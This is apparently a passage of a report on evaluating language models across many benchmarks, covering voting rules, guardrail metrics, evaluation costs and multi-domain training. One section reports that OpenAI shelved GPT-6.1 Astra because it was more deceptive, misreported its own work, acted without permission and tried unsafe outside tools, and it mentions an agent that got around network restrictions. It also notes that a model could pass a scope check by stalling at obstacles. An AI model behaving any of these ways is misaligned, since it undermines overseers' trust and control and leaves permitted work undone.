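- **Group-separable:** in any set of models, there is a group that each ranking places entirely above or entirely below the rest. With three models, at least one of them never comes in the middle.
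- **Distance-restricted:** any two rankings disagree about at most one pair of models.

A, B and C meet none of these conditions, because each is first, second and last on some benchmark, and the mathematics and code rankings disagree about two pairs. If A scored 61 on code instead of 58, it would never come last. The rankings would then be single-peaked along the line B, A, C, and A would beat both B and C by majority. So a difference small enough to be noise can determine whether there is a circle.

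Gordienko and colleagues checked how often real data have this structure, using HELM's results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. The voters here are different measurements on the same questions, such as accuracy, response time and answer length. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The researchers found circles of this kind in 51 of the 57 subjects.

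A subject counts toward the 51 even if only one set of three models forms a circle, so the count doesn't mean that most comparisons go wrong. Gordienko and colleagues also formed 83 sets of models, most with three to five members, and combined each with 42 sets of metrics. Majority voting gave a consistent order in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one of the three conditions held in every subject.

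The choice of metrics made a large difference. These are the results for individual subjects with three metrics:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority order is consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.4% | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.8% | 53.6% | 80.8% |

The first row is close to 100% largely because the accuracy metrics differ only slightly, in how much extra text or formatting they allow in a correct answer. A suite that covers mathematics, coding, safety and long documents probably resembles the last row more. It would also have far more than three voters, and the single-peaked and distance-restricted conditions held less often as the number of metrics grew. With 200 benchmarks, any of the conditions fails if a single ranking doesn't fit it.

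When the conditions fail, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether the majority order is consistent anyway. If it isn't, the team can look for a model that beats every other model. If there is none, they can find the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then use other priorities to choose from this shortlist. The researchers tried the procedure on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Only four met one of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent order and another 21 had an overall winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the original set of models.

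In the example, the shortlist is A, B and C, so the team would still need another rule.

### Why "no score may drop" stops working

A cautious team might accept a change only if it makes the model better on at least one evaluation and worse on none. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. This rule requires no weights, and its results are hard to object to, but it often gives no answer. For example, none of the three checkpoints is a Pareto improvement on another.

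With a large suite, the rule rejects almost every change. The table shows how often a change would pass if it truly improved every evaluation by the same amount, assuming that noise is independent across evaluations. The improvement is measured in standard errors of the difference between the two models' scores.

| True improvement on every evaluation | 10 evaluations | 50 evaluations | 200 evaluations |
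|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 standard error | 18% | 0.02% | almost never |
| 2 standard errors | 79% | 32% | 1% |
| 3 standard errors | 99% | 93% | 76% |

A change that truly improves every result by two standard errors is very good, but with 200 evaluations, a strict rule against any drop in score would reject it 99% of the time because of noise. Changes also tend to cause real losses on some evaluations. Tülu 3's new data mix lowered the TruthfulQA score, so the strict rule would have rejected it despite the much higher average.

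A team can keep a veto from blocking too many harmless changes by allowing small drops, but this works better when the veto covers few evaluations. With 200 evaluations, the team would have to tolerate drops of about 3.5 standard errors on each to let 95% of harmless changes through. It would then miss a real drop of three standard errors on one evaluation about two-thirds of the time. If the veto covered only five evaluations, the team could set the tolerance at 2.3 standard errors and would miss such a drop on one of them only about a quarter of the time.

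### An overall criterion and a few guardrails

Companies that run large numbers of experiments on websites have the same problem. They show a new version to some users and the old version to others, then compare hundreds of metrics. Ron Kohavi, who led experimentation at Microsoft, describes the usual solution with Diane Tang and Ya Xu in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020). The company gives its metrics three different jobs:

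- An overall evaluation criterion, which may combine several metrics, defines what counts as an improvement. The company agrees on it before the experiment.
- A few guardrail metrics, such as loading time or crashes, can block a change even if the overall criterion improves.
- All the other metrics are diagnostic. They help people to understand a result, but none of them can approve or block a change alone.

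Kohavi, Tang and Xu suggest limiting key metrics to about five. They also warn that a poorly chosen criterion can improve when the product gets worse. When a bug in Microsoft's search engine Bing gave users very poor results, queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. A better criterion for a search engine is how often people come back.

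In model development, the overall criterion could be a weighted average of cluster averages, with minimum scores on a few evaluations where a loss would be unacceptable. The remaining evaluations, possibly hundreds, would be diagnostic. If many diagnostic scores fell together, someone would investigate, but one bad score out of 200 wouldn't stop a change.

A guardrail rests on the strong assumption that no gain elsewhere can make up for a score below the floor. Above the floor, extra points count only through the overall criterion. With a floor of 88 on instruction following, the team releases C and gives up 20 points in mathematics compared with A. With a floor of 86, A passes and wins on the plain mean. Since moving the floor by two points can change which candidate is released, the team needs a good reason for the exact number.

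It also needs a precise measurement. With as much noise between runs as Ai2 found for IFEval, a checkpoint whose true score is 86 would reach 88 about once in 80 runs, so a team that tests hundreds of such checkpoints should expect a few to pass by luck. Rerunning the test on any checkpoint that passes would catch most of these.

Floors set relative to the latest model can also let quality slip gradually. If each accepted change may lower a score by half a point, ten changes can lower it by five. Measuring every candidate against the same fixed level, or against one older model, prevents this.

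There is little public evidence that AI laboratories combine all three parts. The Tülu 3 team used its average as something like an overall criterion, but it accepted the fall in safety, so any safety floor must have been lower than the released model's score. Lambert's report that laboratories prioritize about fifty evaluations from a longer list fits the distinction between key and diagnostic metrics, although fifty would be a lot of guardrails. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". This is an early guardrail, since even OpenAI's own staff can't use a model until it passes. The overview fits the arrangement Kohavi and his co-authors describe, but it doesn't show that OpenAI also uses a single overall criterion.

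### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A more visible case came in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

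Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also become more capable at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. A plain average over a suite of mostly capability tests might well have supported releasing it.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it told users about its work. This sounds like a minimum standard that the model had to meet regardless of its other results. But Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations, so the rule may have been that safety scores must not fall.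 The news reports don't give the scores or thresholds, or say whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results.

One decision is also not enough to tell a floor from a very heavy weight. With a floor, no gain in capability would have saved the release, whereas a larger gain might have if safety was only heavily weighted. Jain also said that "there's a trade-off" in anything regarding safety and alignment, which could describe either. Recent incidents may have influenced the decision too, since OpenAI had just paused some work on its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions.

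The case also shows why some guardrails need to be paired. According to Digital Trends, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If a team set a minimum score only for staying in scope, a model could pass by stopping at every difficulty. That model would fail a second minimum for finishing permitted tasks.

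OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the model's performance on professional work but gives no results for the tests the previous version failed. Those results would help show whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both versions.

### Who sets the weights?

A team can use statistics to measure how noisy a score is and to check whether two benchmarks overlap, but somebody has to decide how many points in mathematics would make up for a point lost on safety. A team that uses the plain mean has often left that decision to the people who wrote the benchmarks. Skills with answers that are easy to check tend to have more benchmarks, so they get more weight in the mean.

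A team that can't agree on weights in advance can work them out from its own decisions. Kohavi, Tang and Xu suggest accepting a change if some key metrics improve and none gets worse, rejecting it if some get worse and none improves, and discussing the mixed cases. After enough mixed cases, the team can look for weights that would have produced the same decisions. In the example, a team that chose B over A would show that it values four points in code more than five in mathematics plus one in instruction following. Weights found this way preserve any bad judgment in the past decisions.

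The people making these choices don't necessarily want what users want, and users don't all want the same thing. The website LMArena asks visitors to compare answers from two models, then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single strength and predicts votes from the differences between strengths. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that this is the wrong statistical model when users have conflicting preferences, so its scores may not represent what people want. The paper takes from social choice theory the principle that a large group with similar preferences deserves fair representation in the result. If 60% of users mainly write code and prefer B, while 40% need exact instruction following and prefer C, then ranking B first gives the second group nothing, though a laboratory could release both models.

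When a team can release only one model, it can still report how much the decision depends on the weights, for example that A wins unless code has more than 43% of the weight. Someone who believes code deserves half the weight then knows that the disagreement is about priorities and that running the benchmarks again won't settle it.

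## How can a team afford to run a broad suite throughout development?

A project the size of Tülu 3 produces about 1,000 checkpoints. Scoring each one on ten evaluations takes 10,000 runs, and scoring each on 200 evaluations takes 200,000. Running each evaluation eight times to reduce noise would raise the larger figure to 1.6 million.

Whether a team can afford a broad suite depends more on the kind of evaluations in it than on their number. On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to pick a letter, but in an agentic evaluation it may take dozens of steps with tools before anyone can grade the result, and one run of the benchmark can cost thousands of dollars. Teams can keep the cost down by running cheap evaluations often and expensive ones rarely, but this works only if the cheap ones lead to the same decisions as the expensive ones would.

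### What a run costs

Most public figures for agents come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). As *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes, it has nine benchmarks covering web navigation, software engineering, scientific research and customer service. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the website Hugging Face, puts the bill at about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts at tasks, or $1.84 per attempt. These are some of its figures for running one agent through one benchmark:

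| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service for an airline | $0.31–$180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing the results of 45 papers | $2–$510 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing 50 software bugs | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | $8–$2,829 |
| PaperBench (not part of HAL) | Replicating 20 machine-learning papers | about $9,500 |

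Much of the range comes from the price of the model. Claude Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million input tokens, 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The harness also affects the cost. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent reached 40% accuracy for $1,577, while another, with a different model and harness, reached 42% for $171. A team could therefore save money by switching to a cheaper harness before it drops any benchmarks. But it may then be testing a set-up nobody will use, and Lambert warns that frontier models do worse outside the harness in which they were trained.

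*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on a selection of HAL benchmarks at roughly $800. At that price, scoring 1,000 checkpoints once would cost $800,000, and scoring each eight times would cost $6.4 million. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass over SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars. A pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three frontier models.

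Lambert tells his students in a lecture that in-depth runs of a modern agentic suite can cost over $100,000. He credits the figure to Florian Brand, who made several of the slides, and doesn't say how many models or repeats it covers. Twenty-eight runs at $100,000 each would cost more than the final training of Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, which Ai2 estimates would cost $2.75 million at market prices, not counting earlier experiments on smaller models.

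Many of these figures are based on what outsiders pay to use a model. A laboratory that runs its own model presumably pays less, for chips and electricity, but evaluation also takes up chip time that could be used for training. *Olmo 3* describes a fine-tuning cycle in which Ai2 trained four versions of the model in parallel with different learning rates, each on 256 GPUs, for 36 hours. Ai2 then spent about 12 hours, a quarter of the two-day cycle, evaluating the checkpoints, merging some of them (combining their parameters into one model) and confirming the final choice. Evaluation uses a larger share of computing in post-training than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write at length before they answer.

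For small models, evaluation can cost more than training. The research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 Pythia models, 2,464 in total. The Hugging Face article quotes Perlitz and colleagues, who noted that evaluating checkpoints on this scale may cost more than pretraining.

### How Ai2 built a suite of 43 benchmarks

Ai2 built the OlmoBaseEval suite to evaluate the pretrained version of Olmo 3. It has 43 tasks, more than four times as many as the suite for Olmo 2, and Ai2 has published how it chose and grouped them. The team wanted to make most decisions about data using models of up to a billion parameters. But models that small often do no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and the differences between their scores can be smaller than the noise.

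The team chose benchmarks for the skills it cared about, mainly science, medicine, mathematics and code. It then collected 23,000 scores from 70 models that other organizations had released, and used those scores to group benchmarks that rank models similarly.

The grouping used Ward's method, a clustering procedure from 1963. Each benchmark starts as its own cluster. At each step, the method merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation inside clusters:

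cost of merging A and B = (n_A × n_B) / (n_A + n_B) × (distance between their averages)²

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of benchmarks in the two clusters. Suppose three benchmarks rank four models. The first gives ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, the second gives 1, 2, 4, 3, and the third gives 4, 3, 2, 1. The formula gives 1 for merging the first two and 9 or 10 for merging either of them with the third, so the procedure merges the first two. Adding the third to that pair would then give 12.3. The procedure would eventually put everything into one cluster, so a person has to decide where to stop. Ai2's team picked the threshold by hand to get a manageable number of clusters that were still specific enough to be useful.

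The team also corrected the result by hand. It moved a few tasks so that each cluster had one format, for example by putting all tasks that require running code together, and split the multiple-choice questions in two. The final clusters were:

| Cluster | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, STEM | Science and medical questions |
| Multiple choice, non-STEM | Humanities, social science, common sense and reading |
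| GenQA | Mostly short answers in the model's own words |
| Math | GSM8K, a variant of it, and MATH |
| Code | Writing programs |
| Code FIM | Filling a gap in existing code |

Teams have good reason to separate answer formats, because a model's score can depend heavily on the format. On the reading test CoQA, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4 when it had to write its own answers and 95.8 on a multiple-choice version. Olmo 3 32B scored 74.1 and 96.4. An average of the two versions would be a poor measure of how well either model reads.

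Next, the team looked for measurements that work on small models. It examined 25 small models from the Olmo 2 project alongside the 70 released ones, and built an "easy" suite from tasks with known correct answers. This suite scores models by bits per byte, which the *Signal and Noise* study had found to be less noisy than accuracy:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

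If a model gives a ten-byte answer a probability of about one in a million, the score is 2.0. If better data raises the probability to one in 33,000, the score improves to 1.5. The model would still almost never write the correct answer, so its accuracy would stay at zero. The method also takes little compute, because the model only reads the answer and doesn't generate one.

The team could use the easy suite to choose how much of each data source to include because the experiments needed little compute. It trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on a different random mix, and fitted a formula for each task that predicted its score from the mix. It then searched for the mix with the best predicted average. By a rough calculation, training one of these models took about a two-millionth of the compute used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model. The team used a separate "main" suite,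 which scores actual answers, to guide decisions about the final pretraining run and the midtraining that followed it on a smaller, higher-quality dataset.

The team then checked each benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio, using the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model and ten outside models that were trained with similar compute. It replaced random subsets of 1,000 questions with full question sets where available. It removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. It kept CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's output, but left it out of the code average because it was so noisy.

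Finally, the team set aside four benchmarks and didn't run Olmo 3 on them before release. Three of them have a fairly clear counterpart in the development suite. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter models:

| Evaluation | Olmo 2 | Olmo 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math cluster | 53.9 | 61.9 | +8.0 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (held out) | 22.0 | 29.6 | +7.6 |
| Code cluster | 20.5 | 39.7 | +19.2 |
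| LBPP, Python problems (held out) | 8.2 | 21.8 | +13.6 |
| Multiple choice, STEM | 75.3 | 74.5 | −0.8 |
| Multiple choice, non-STEM | 84.2 | 85.6 | +1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (held out) | 46.9 | 49.7 | +2.8 |

The fourth, BigBenchHard, rose from 64.6 to 77.6, though it was held out only from decisions about the base model, since Ai2's post-training suite includes it. The gains over Olmo 2 carried over well to the held-out benchmarks, but comparisons with other companies' models are less reassuring. Olmo 3 nearly ties Llama 3.1 70B on the math cluster (61.9 to 62.0) but scores well below it on DeepMind Mathematics (29.6 to 40.3). Overfitting could explain this, but another open model, Gaperon 24B, scores 28.3 on DeepMind Mathematics despite scoring only 20.7 on the math cluster, so the held-out test seems to depend on something besides the skills in the cluster.

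OlmoBaseEval still relies on a lot of judgment. People chose the skills, the benchmarks, the stopping point, the manual moves and the tasks to remove. The size of each cluster also affects how much each benchmark counts. The Math cluster has three benchmarks and the non-STEM cluster has 11, so a one-point gain on GSM8K raises the Math average almost four times as much as a one-point gain on SQuAD raises the non-STEM average.

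Ai2 wanted the benchmarks in a cluster to respond similarly to a change in training data, but it tested whether they rank finished models from different organizations similarly. Benchmarks that pass this test may still respond differently to a data change, for the same reasons that BenchPress may not work on checkpoints. Ai2 could check its clusters by comparing how scores on the benchmarks in each one changed across its own data experiments.

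### When small models predict large ones

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small training runs lead to the right choice of pretraining data. The study trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets and 14 model sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. However, most of the repeat runs below the largest size stopped after a quarter of the planned training. The project took about 820,000 GPU-hours, or $1.6 million at the price Ai2 uses for Olmo 3.

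The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. As in the *Signal and Noise* study, the measure was decision accuracy, here based on the average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that scored higher with 150-million-parameter models also scored higher with billion-parameter models. Training a small model takes only about 2% of the computing needed for the large one, because it has fewer parameters and uses less training data.

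The other 20% are probably mostly pairs of datasets that differ little, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. But picking the best of 25 datasets depends on many comparisons, so a team's chance of finding the best one may be well below 80%.

The amount of computing needed varied greatly by benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, gave useful predictions with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for the large model. HellaSwag needed much more, and predictions for BoolQ were hardly better than chance until the "small" model was a partly trained copy of the large one. A team can therefore rely on small runs for some benchmarks but needs larger runs for others.

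Using the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy made MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the coding tests MBPP and HumanEval more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the computing. Predictions from accuracy had been close to chance for the two coding tests. However, accuracy tended to become the better predictor as the small models approached the size of the large one, so the probability metric is most useful in the smallest experiments.

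The proxy didn't work for mathematics, where its predictions of the large models' accuracy stayed close to chance on two benchmarks. The predictions were right more than 80% of the time only when Magnusson and colleagues also ranked the large models by the probability they gave to correct solutions. This matters for Olmo 3, because its easy suite uses the same sort of measurement, and data that makes correct solutions more probable may not produce a model that solves more problems. However, billion-parameter models solve so few of these problems that their ranking by accuracy could be largely noise, which would be hard for any proxy to predict.

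The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting curves to several small models instead of simply ranking models of one size. A typical version has two steps. The first predicts the model's loss L from computing C, and the second predicts accuracy from the loss:

L = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The remaining letters are constants fitted to the small models. The curves can in principle identify a dataset that starts behind another and overtakes it as models grow, which a ranking at one size can't. But none of the eight methods led to better decisions than the simple ranking for the same amount of computing.

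These results cover pretraining data, multiple-choice and short coding tests, and a target model of a billion parameters. They don't show that a billion-parameter model can be used to choose data for one a hundred times larger. Bits per byte, one of the cheapest proxies, also has no obvious version for agent evaluations, which cost the most to run. An agent can fix a bug in many different ways, so there is no single correct answer to assign a probability to.

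### Quick checks and broader suites

Where no proxy exists, a team can save money by running expensive evaluations on fewer checkpoints. Suppose a quick check costs $5 per checkpoint, a broader suite $500 and the full suite $10,000. Running the full suite on 1,000 checkpoints would cost $10 million. Running the quick check on all 1,000, the broader suite on the best 50 and the full suite on three finalists would cost $60,000.

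Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams describe a real system of this kind in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). The model suggests edits while a programmer types. During reinforcement learning, the team selected checkpoints in four stages:

1. Every 100 training steps, test a checkpoint on 19 cases that a good model must handle. If one does well, also test the checkpoints around it, perhaps every ten steps.
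2. Run the promising ones on four larger benchmarks.
3. Have the team use the strongest candidates in its own work, and run larger studies with human evaluators.
4. Test the remaining candidates on randomly chosen users, usually for at least a week, and compare the results with those of the current system.

If no checkpoint is good enough at one stage, the team returns to an earlier one.

The 19 cases are a canary benchmark, a small test meant to give early warning of trouble. The team wrote them after it found that the model was inserting code in slightly the wrong place, for example putting a new password field before the email field instead of after it. The larger benchmarks and the tests on users had both missed this. Another language model grades each answer pass or fail by comparing it with examples of good and bad answers. Microsoft's teams describe the test as a guardrail against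 known failures, not an estimate of overall quality.

Simple probability shows why that is the right way to use it. Suppose that the 19 cases were a random sample of what users ask for, and that a training change made the model fail on some share of requests it used to handle:

| Share of requests the change breaks | Chance that at least one of the 19 cases fails |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 62% |
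| 10% | 86% |
| 20% | 99% |

A model could get a perfect score and still fail up to about 15% of such requests. But the cases aren't random. They came from known failures, so the test will catch those failures more often than the table suggests, and it may miss a new kind of failure however common it is.

The test is also poor at ranking good checkpoints. With 19 cases, one checkpoint would have to fail at least six that another passes, even if it passed none that the other fails, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. When the team looks more closely around a promising checkpoint, that checkpoint may have scored well partly by chance.

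A small test can screen out bad checkpoints efficiently. Suppose a checkpoint must pass at least 17 of 19 cases. One with a 95% chance of passing each case would pass the test 93% of the time, and one with an 80% chance would pass 24% of the time. The team would avoid about three-quarters of the spending on weak checkpoints and lose 7% of the strong ones, which is a good trade when it has many similar checkpoints to choose from.

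The losses are harder to accept when a quick check doesn't test a skill at all. If it contains no long documents, a checkpoint that is especially good with them has no advantage in the first stage, and one that has become bad with them can't be rejected for it until a later stage. A team can estimate how much it loses by occasionally sending a few randomly chosen rejects to the next stage. If they do as well there as the checkpoints that passed, the quick check isn't selecting for anything useful.

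The team still has to use judgment at the last stage. In the test on users, the final version of the Copilot model had 10% fewer dismissed suggestions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The team considers the uncertainty of each result and reports from people who used the model, and may delay a release even when no guardrail has fallen significantly.

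### Fewer questions per benchmark

Another way to reduce computing is to keep every benchmark but use fewer questions from each. This works well for ranking released models on static tests. According to the Hugging Face article, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computing for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost no change in the order of the models. The tinyBenchmarks method estimates a model's MMLU score from 100 of about 14,000 questions, with an error of about 2%. It chooses the questions using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

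As with BenchPress, an error of this size matters much more for checkpoints than for released models. Two similar checkpoints can also differ on only a few of just 100 questions. For Olmo 3, Ai2 switched from subsets to full question sets because it was trying to detect small differences.

Savings are smaller on agentic benchmarks. Keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and largely preserves the ranking. Tasks that nearly every agent solves, or nearly none, add cost without separating the agents. A team has to choose the tasks again as its model improves, because medium tasks become easy. *EarlyEval* instead proposes predicting an agent's success before its run ends.

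### Tools for the development loop

Most evaluation software was made to score finished models. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026) announces a tool for scoring a model still in development. The software runs simple question-and-answer benchmarks directly and uses a container, a sealed environment for code, only when a benchmark needs one. It reports each score with a standard error and a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference reliably distinguishable from noise. It can also match two checkpoints' results question by question, which makes the paired comparisons described earlier easy to run.

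NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator has similar statistics and flags score drops with p-values, according to Chlebus. Its "nel gate" command checks a model's results across a whole suite to help decide whether the model is ready to release.

Chlebus also shows why software for a broad suite has to manage failures. On a version of Humanity's Last Exam in which models can use tools, two of 2,158 questions got stuck for seven days. The model could run Python but had no search tool. It tried to reach Google, met a page that blocks automated visitors, and reasoned at great length about why it couldn't click. The two questions wasted 580 GPU-hours, which a time limit per question would have prevented. NVIDIA's AI monitoring agents saved an estimated 2,600 GPU-hours in two weeks by catching problems early.

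These tools are new. Ai2 released olmo-eval in June 2026, and Chlebus presented the latest NeMo Evaluator as a preview two months earlier. The tools make many evaluations easier to run and interpret, but they don't make long agent runs much cheaper. A team must still decide which benchmarks belong in the suite, how large a drop should block a release, and how many false alarms it will accept across 200 comparisons. It must also avoid running its held-out evaluations during development, which takes more discipline when anyone can run any benchmark on any checkpoint with one command.

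## Why is it hard to improve one model on many targets at once?

A team with precise scores and agreed weights still has to train one model that does well on all its targets. Usually several people each find a change that improves results on their own target, and someone then combines the changes. The combined model can do worse than hoped because a change that raises one score may lower another, as happened in the Tülu 3 runs that did best on GSM8K. Two changes that raise the same score may also improve it by less than the sum of their separate gains, for example because they teach the model the same thing.

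### How the number of interactions grows

On any benchmark, two changes interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = gain from both − gain from A alone − gain from B alone

If A alone adds 3 points, B alone adds 2 and the two together add 4, the interaction is −1.

A set of n changes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten changes make 45 pairs and 200 make 19,900. Testing each pair takes at least one extra training run. A team could test 45 pairs, but 19,900 runs is about twenty times the number of checkpoints in the Tülu 3 project.

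Interactions between changes are also harder to measure than gains. An interaction is calculated from four scores (with neither change, with each one alone, and with both) and a gain from only two, so the noise is about 1.4 times as large. Given the variation between runs that Ai2 found for IFEval, a gain has to reach 2.4 points to be distinguishable from randomness in the answers, and an interaction 3.4 points.

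A more practical approach is to train once with every change and look for a cause only if a score falls. The team can then leave out one change at a time and retrain, as the Tülu 3 team did with its data sources, but that takes 200 runs for 200 changes. Training with each half of the changes separately, and then splitting whichever half lowers the score, finds a single harmful change in about eight rounds. This can fail when two changes are harmful only in combination, because if they land in different halves, neither half lowers the score.

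Training a model for one target can also improve its results on others. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a large open model, describes a version that received extra reinforcement learning in subjects such as the humanities and sociology. Its scores improved in all domains, including those the extra training didn't cover. But a team often can't tell which changes will help each other and which will interfere with each other until it has combined them.

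### Interference between domains

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured interference in a controlled experiment at Xiaomi and Peking University. They used reinforcement learning to train a specialist in each of three domains, all from the same fine-tuned model with 30 billion parameters. Then they tried six ways of combining the three skills in a single model. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how much of each specialist's gain each method achieved, where 0% matches the starting model and 100% matches the specialist.

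| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on all three domains at once | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
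| Distilling the specialists (explained below) | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

When the model learned instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering, its mathematics scores fell during the last stage. Training on all three domains at once avoided this drop and kept at least 84% of every gain.

Distillation, the method Ma and colleagues propose, has the highest average, but its lead over mixed training is uncertain. More than half of the lead comes from SWE-bench Verified, where the distilled model solved 50.4% of 500 problems and the mixed-training model solved 48.8%, in one run each. That eight-problem difference could easily be chance. In two of the domains, distillation also reached its plateau with 25,000 to 30,000 training samples, compared with 150,000 or more for mixed training, but the distillation count excludes the roughly 150,000 samples used to train each specialist.

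*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that adding domains to mixed training also dilutes the learning signal. In its mixed stage, each training step used 512 prompts spread over about 15 domains, from office work to safety. An even split would give each domain about 34 prompts, or two or three if there were 200 domains. NVIDIA found it increasingly difficult to balance the domains, although the stage didn't cause large score drops. Scores rose on ten of the eleven benchmarks in the main comparison and fell by 0.6 points on the other, which is less than the one point that NVIDIA treats as noise in a similar comparison.

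### Rankings that reverse between training stages

A model that looks worse after one stage of training can turn out better after the next. While working on Olmo 3, Ai2's team had two fine-tuned models, A and B, and A scored lower. After direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference fine-tuning, A was much better. If the team had kept only the higher scorer after the first stage, it would have discarded the better starting point. Geng and Lambert (2026) report this in one line of a slide in *Research in the Wild*, without scores, so the only evidence is their own account.

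Measurements in the same slides also show that the same data can help or hurt a model depending on the training method. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to imitate answers from a 3-billion-parameter model lowered its GSM8K score from 76.0 to 70.3, and imitating a 1-billion-parameter model lowered it to 46.4. But when Geng and Lambert used DPO on pairs of these answers, with the larger model's answer as the better one, the score rose to 81.5.

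*No Second Run* (2026), in which SII and Xinxu AI describe the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model, has more detailed evidence of reversals. The team scored each checkpoint directly, then gave it a short course of fine-tuning and scored it again. These two checkpoints come from a group of 13:

| Training step | Average before fine-tuning | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 159,000 | 61.41 (ranked 1st) | 66.22 (ranked 3rd) |
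| 210,000 | 60.76 (ranked 6th) | 66.83 (ranked 1st) |

The two averages use different benchmarks, and the team didn't repeat the fine-tuning with other random seeds, so a swap this small could be noise. The longer trend is more convincing. Between steps 123,000 and 210,000, the direct average stayed near 61 while the average after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Someone looking only at the direct scores might have concluded that further training was pointless.

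The rank correlation between the two averages was 0.80 for these 13 checkpoints and 0.44 for ten later ones. Among the later ten, the two averages gave different orders for 14 of the 44 pairs with different direct scores.

Because of such reversals, a pretraining or fine-tuning team can't fully judge its work by scores from its own stage. It also needs to run its candidate models through at least a scaled-down version of the later stages. If another team then changes one of those stages, the earlier choice may no longer be right.

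### Training specialists and merging them

In 2026, several developers adopted a method that postpones combining domains. They train a separate specialist model for each domain, then train one student model to imitate all of them. This is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, where "distillation" means training one model to match another and "on-policy" means the student trains on text it wrote itself. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers, his former Ai2 colleague, trace the method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model.

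According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi wanted to avoid a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. The recipe works like this:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on examples from every domain.
2. Make a copy for each domain and train it on that domain alone, usually by reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's domains included search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety.
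3. Take another copy as the student, give it a prompt from one of the domains, and let it write an answer.
4. Run the answer through that domain's specialist to find how probable each token is under the specialist.
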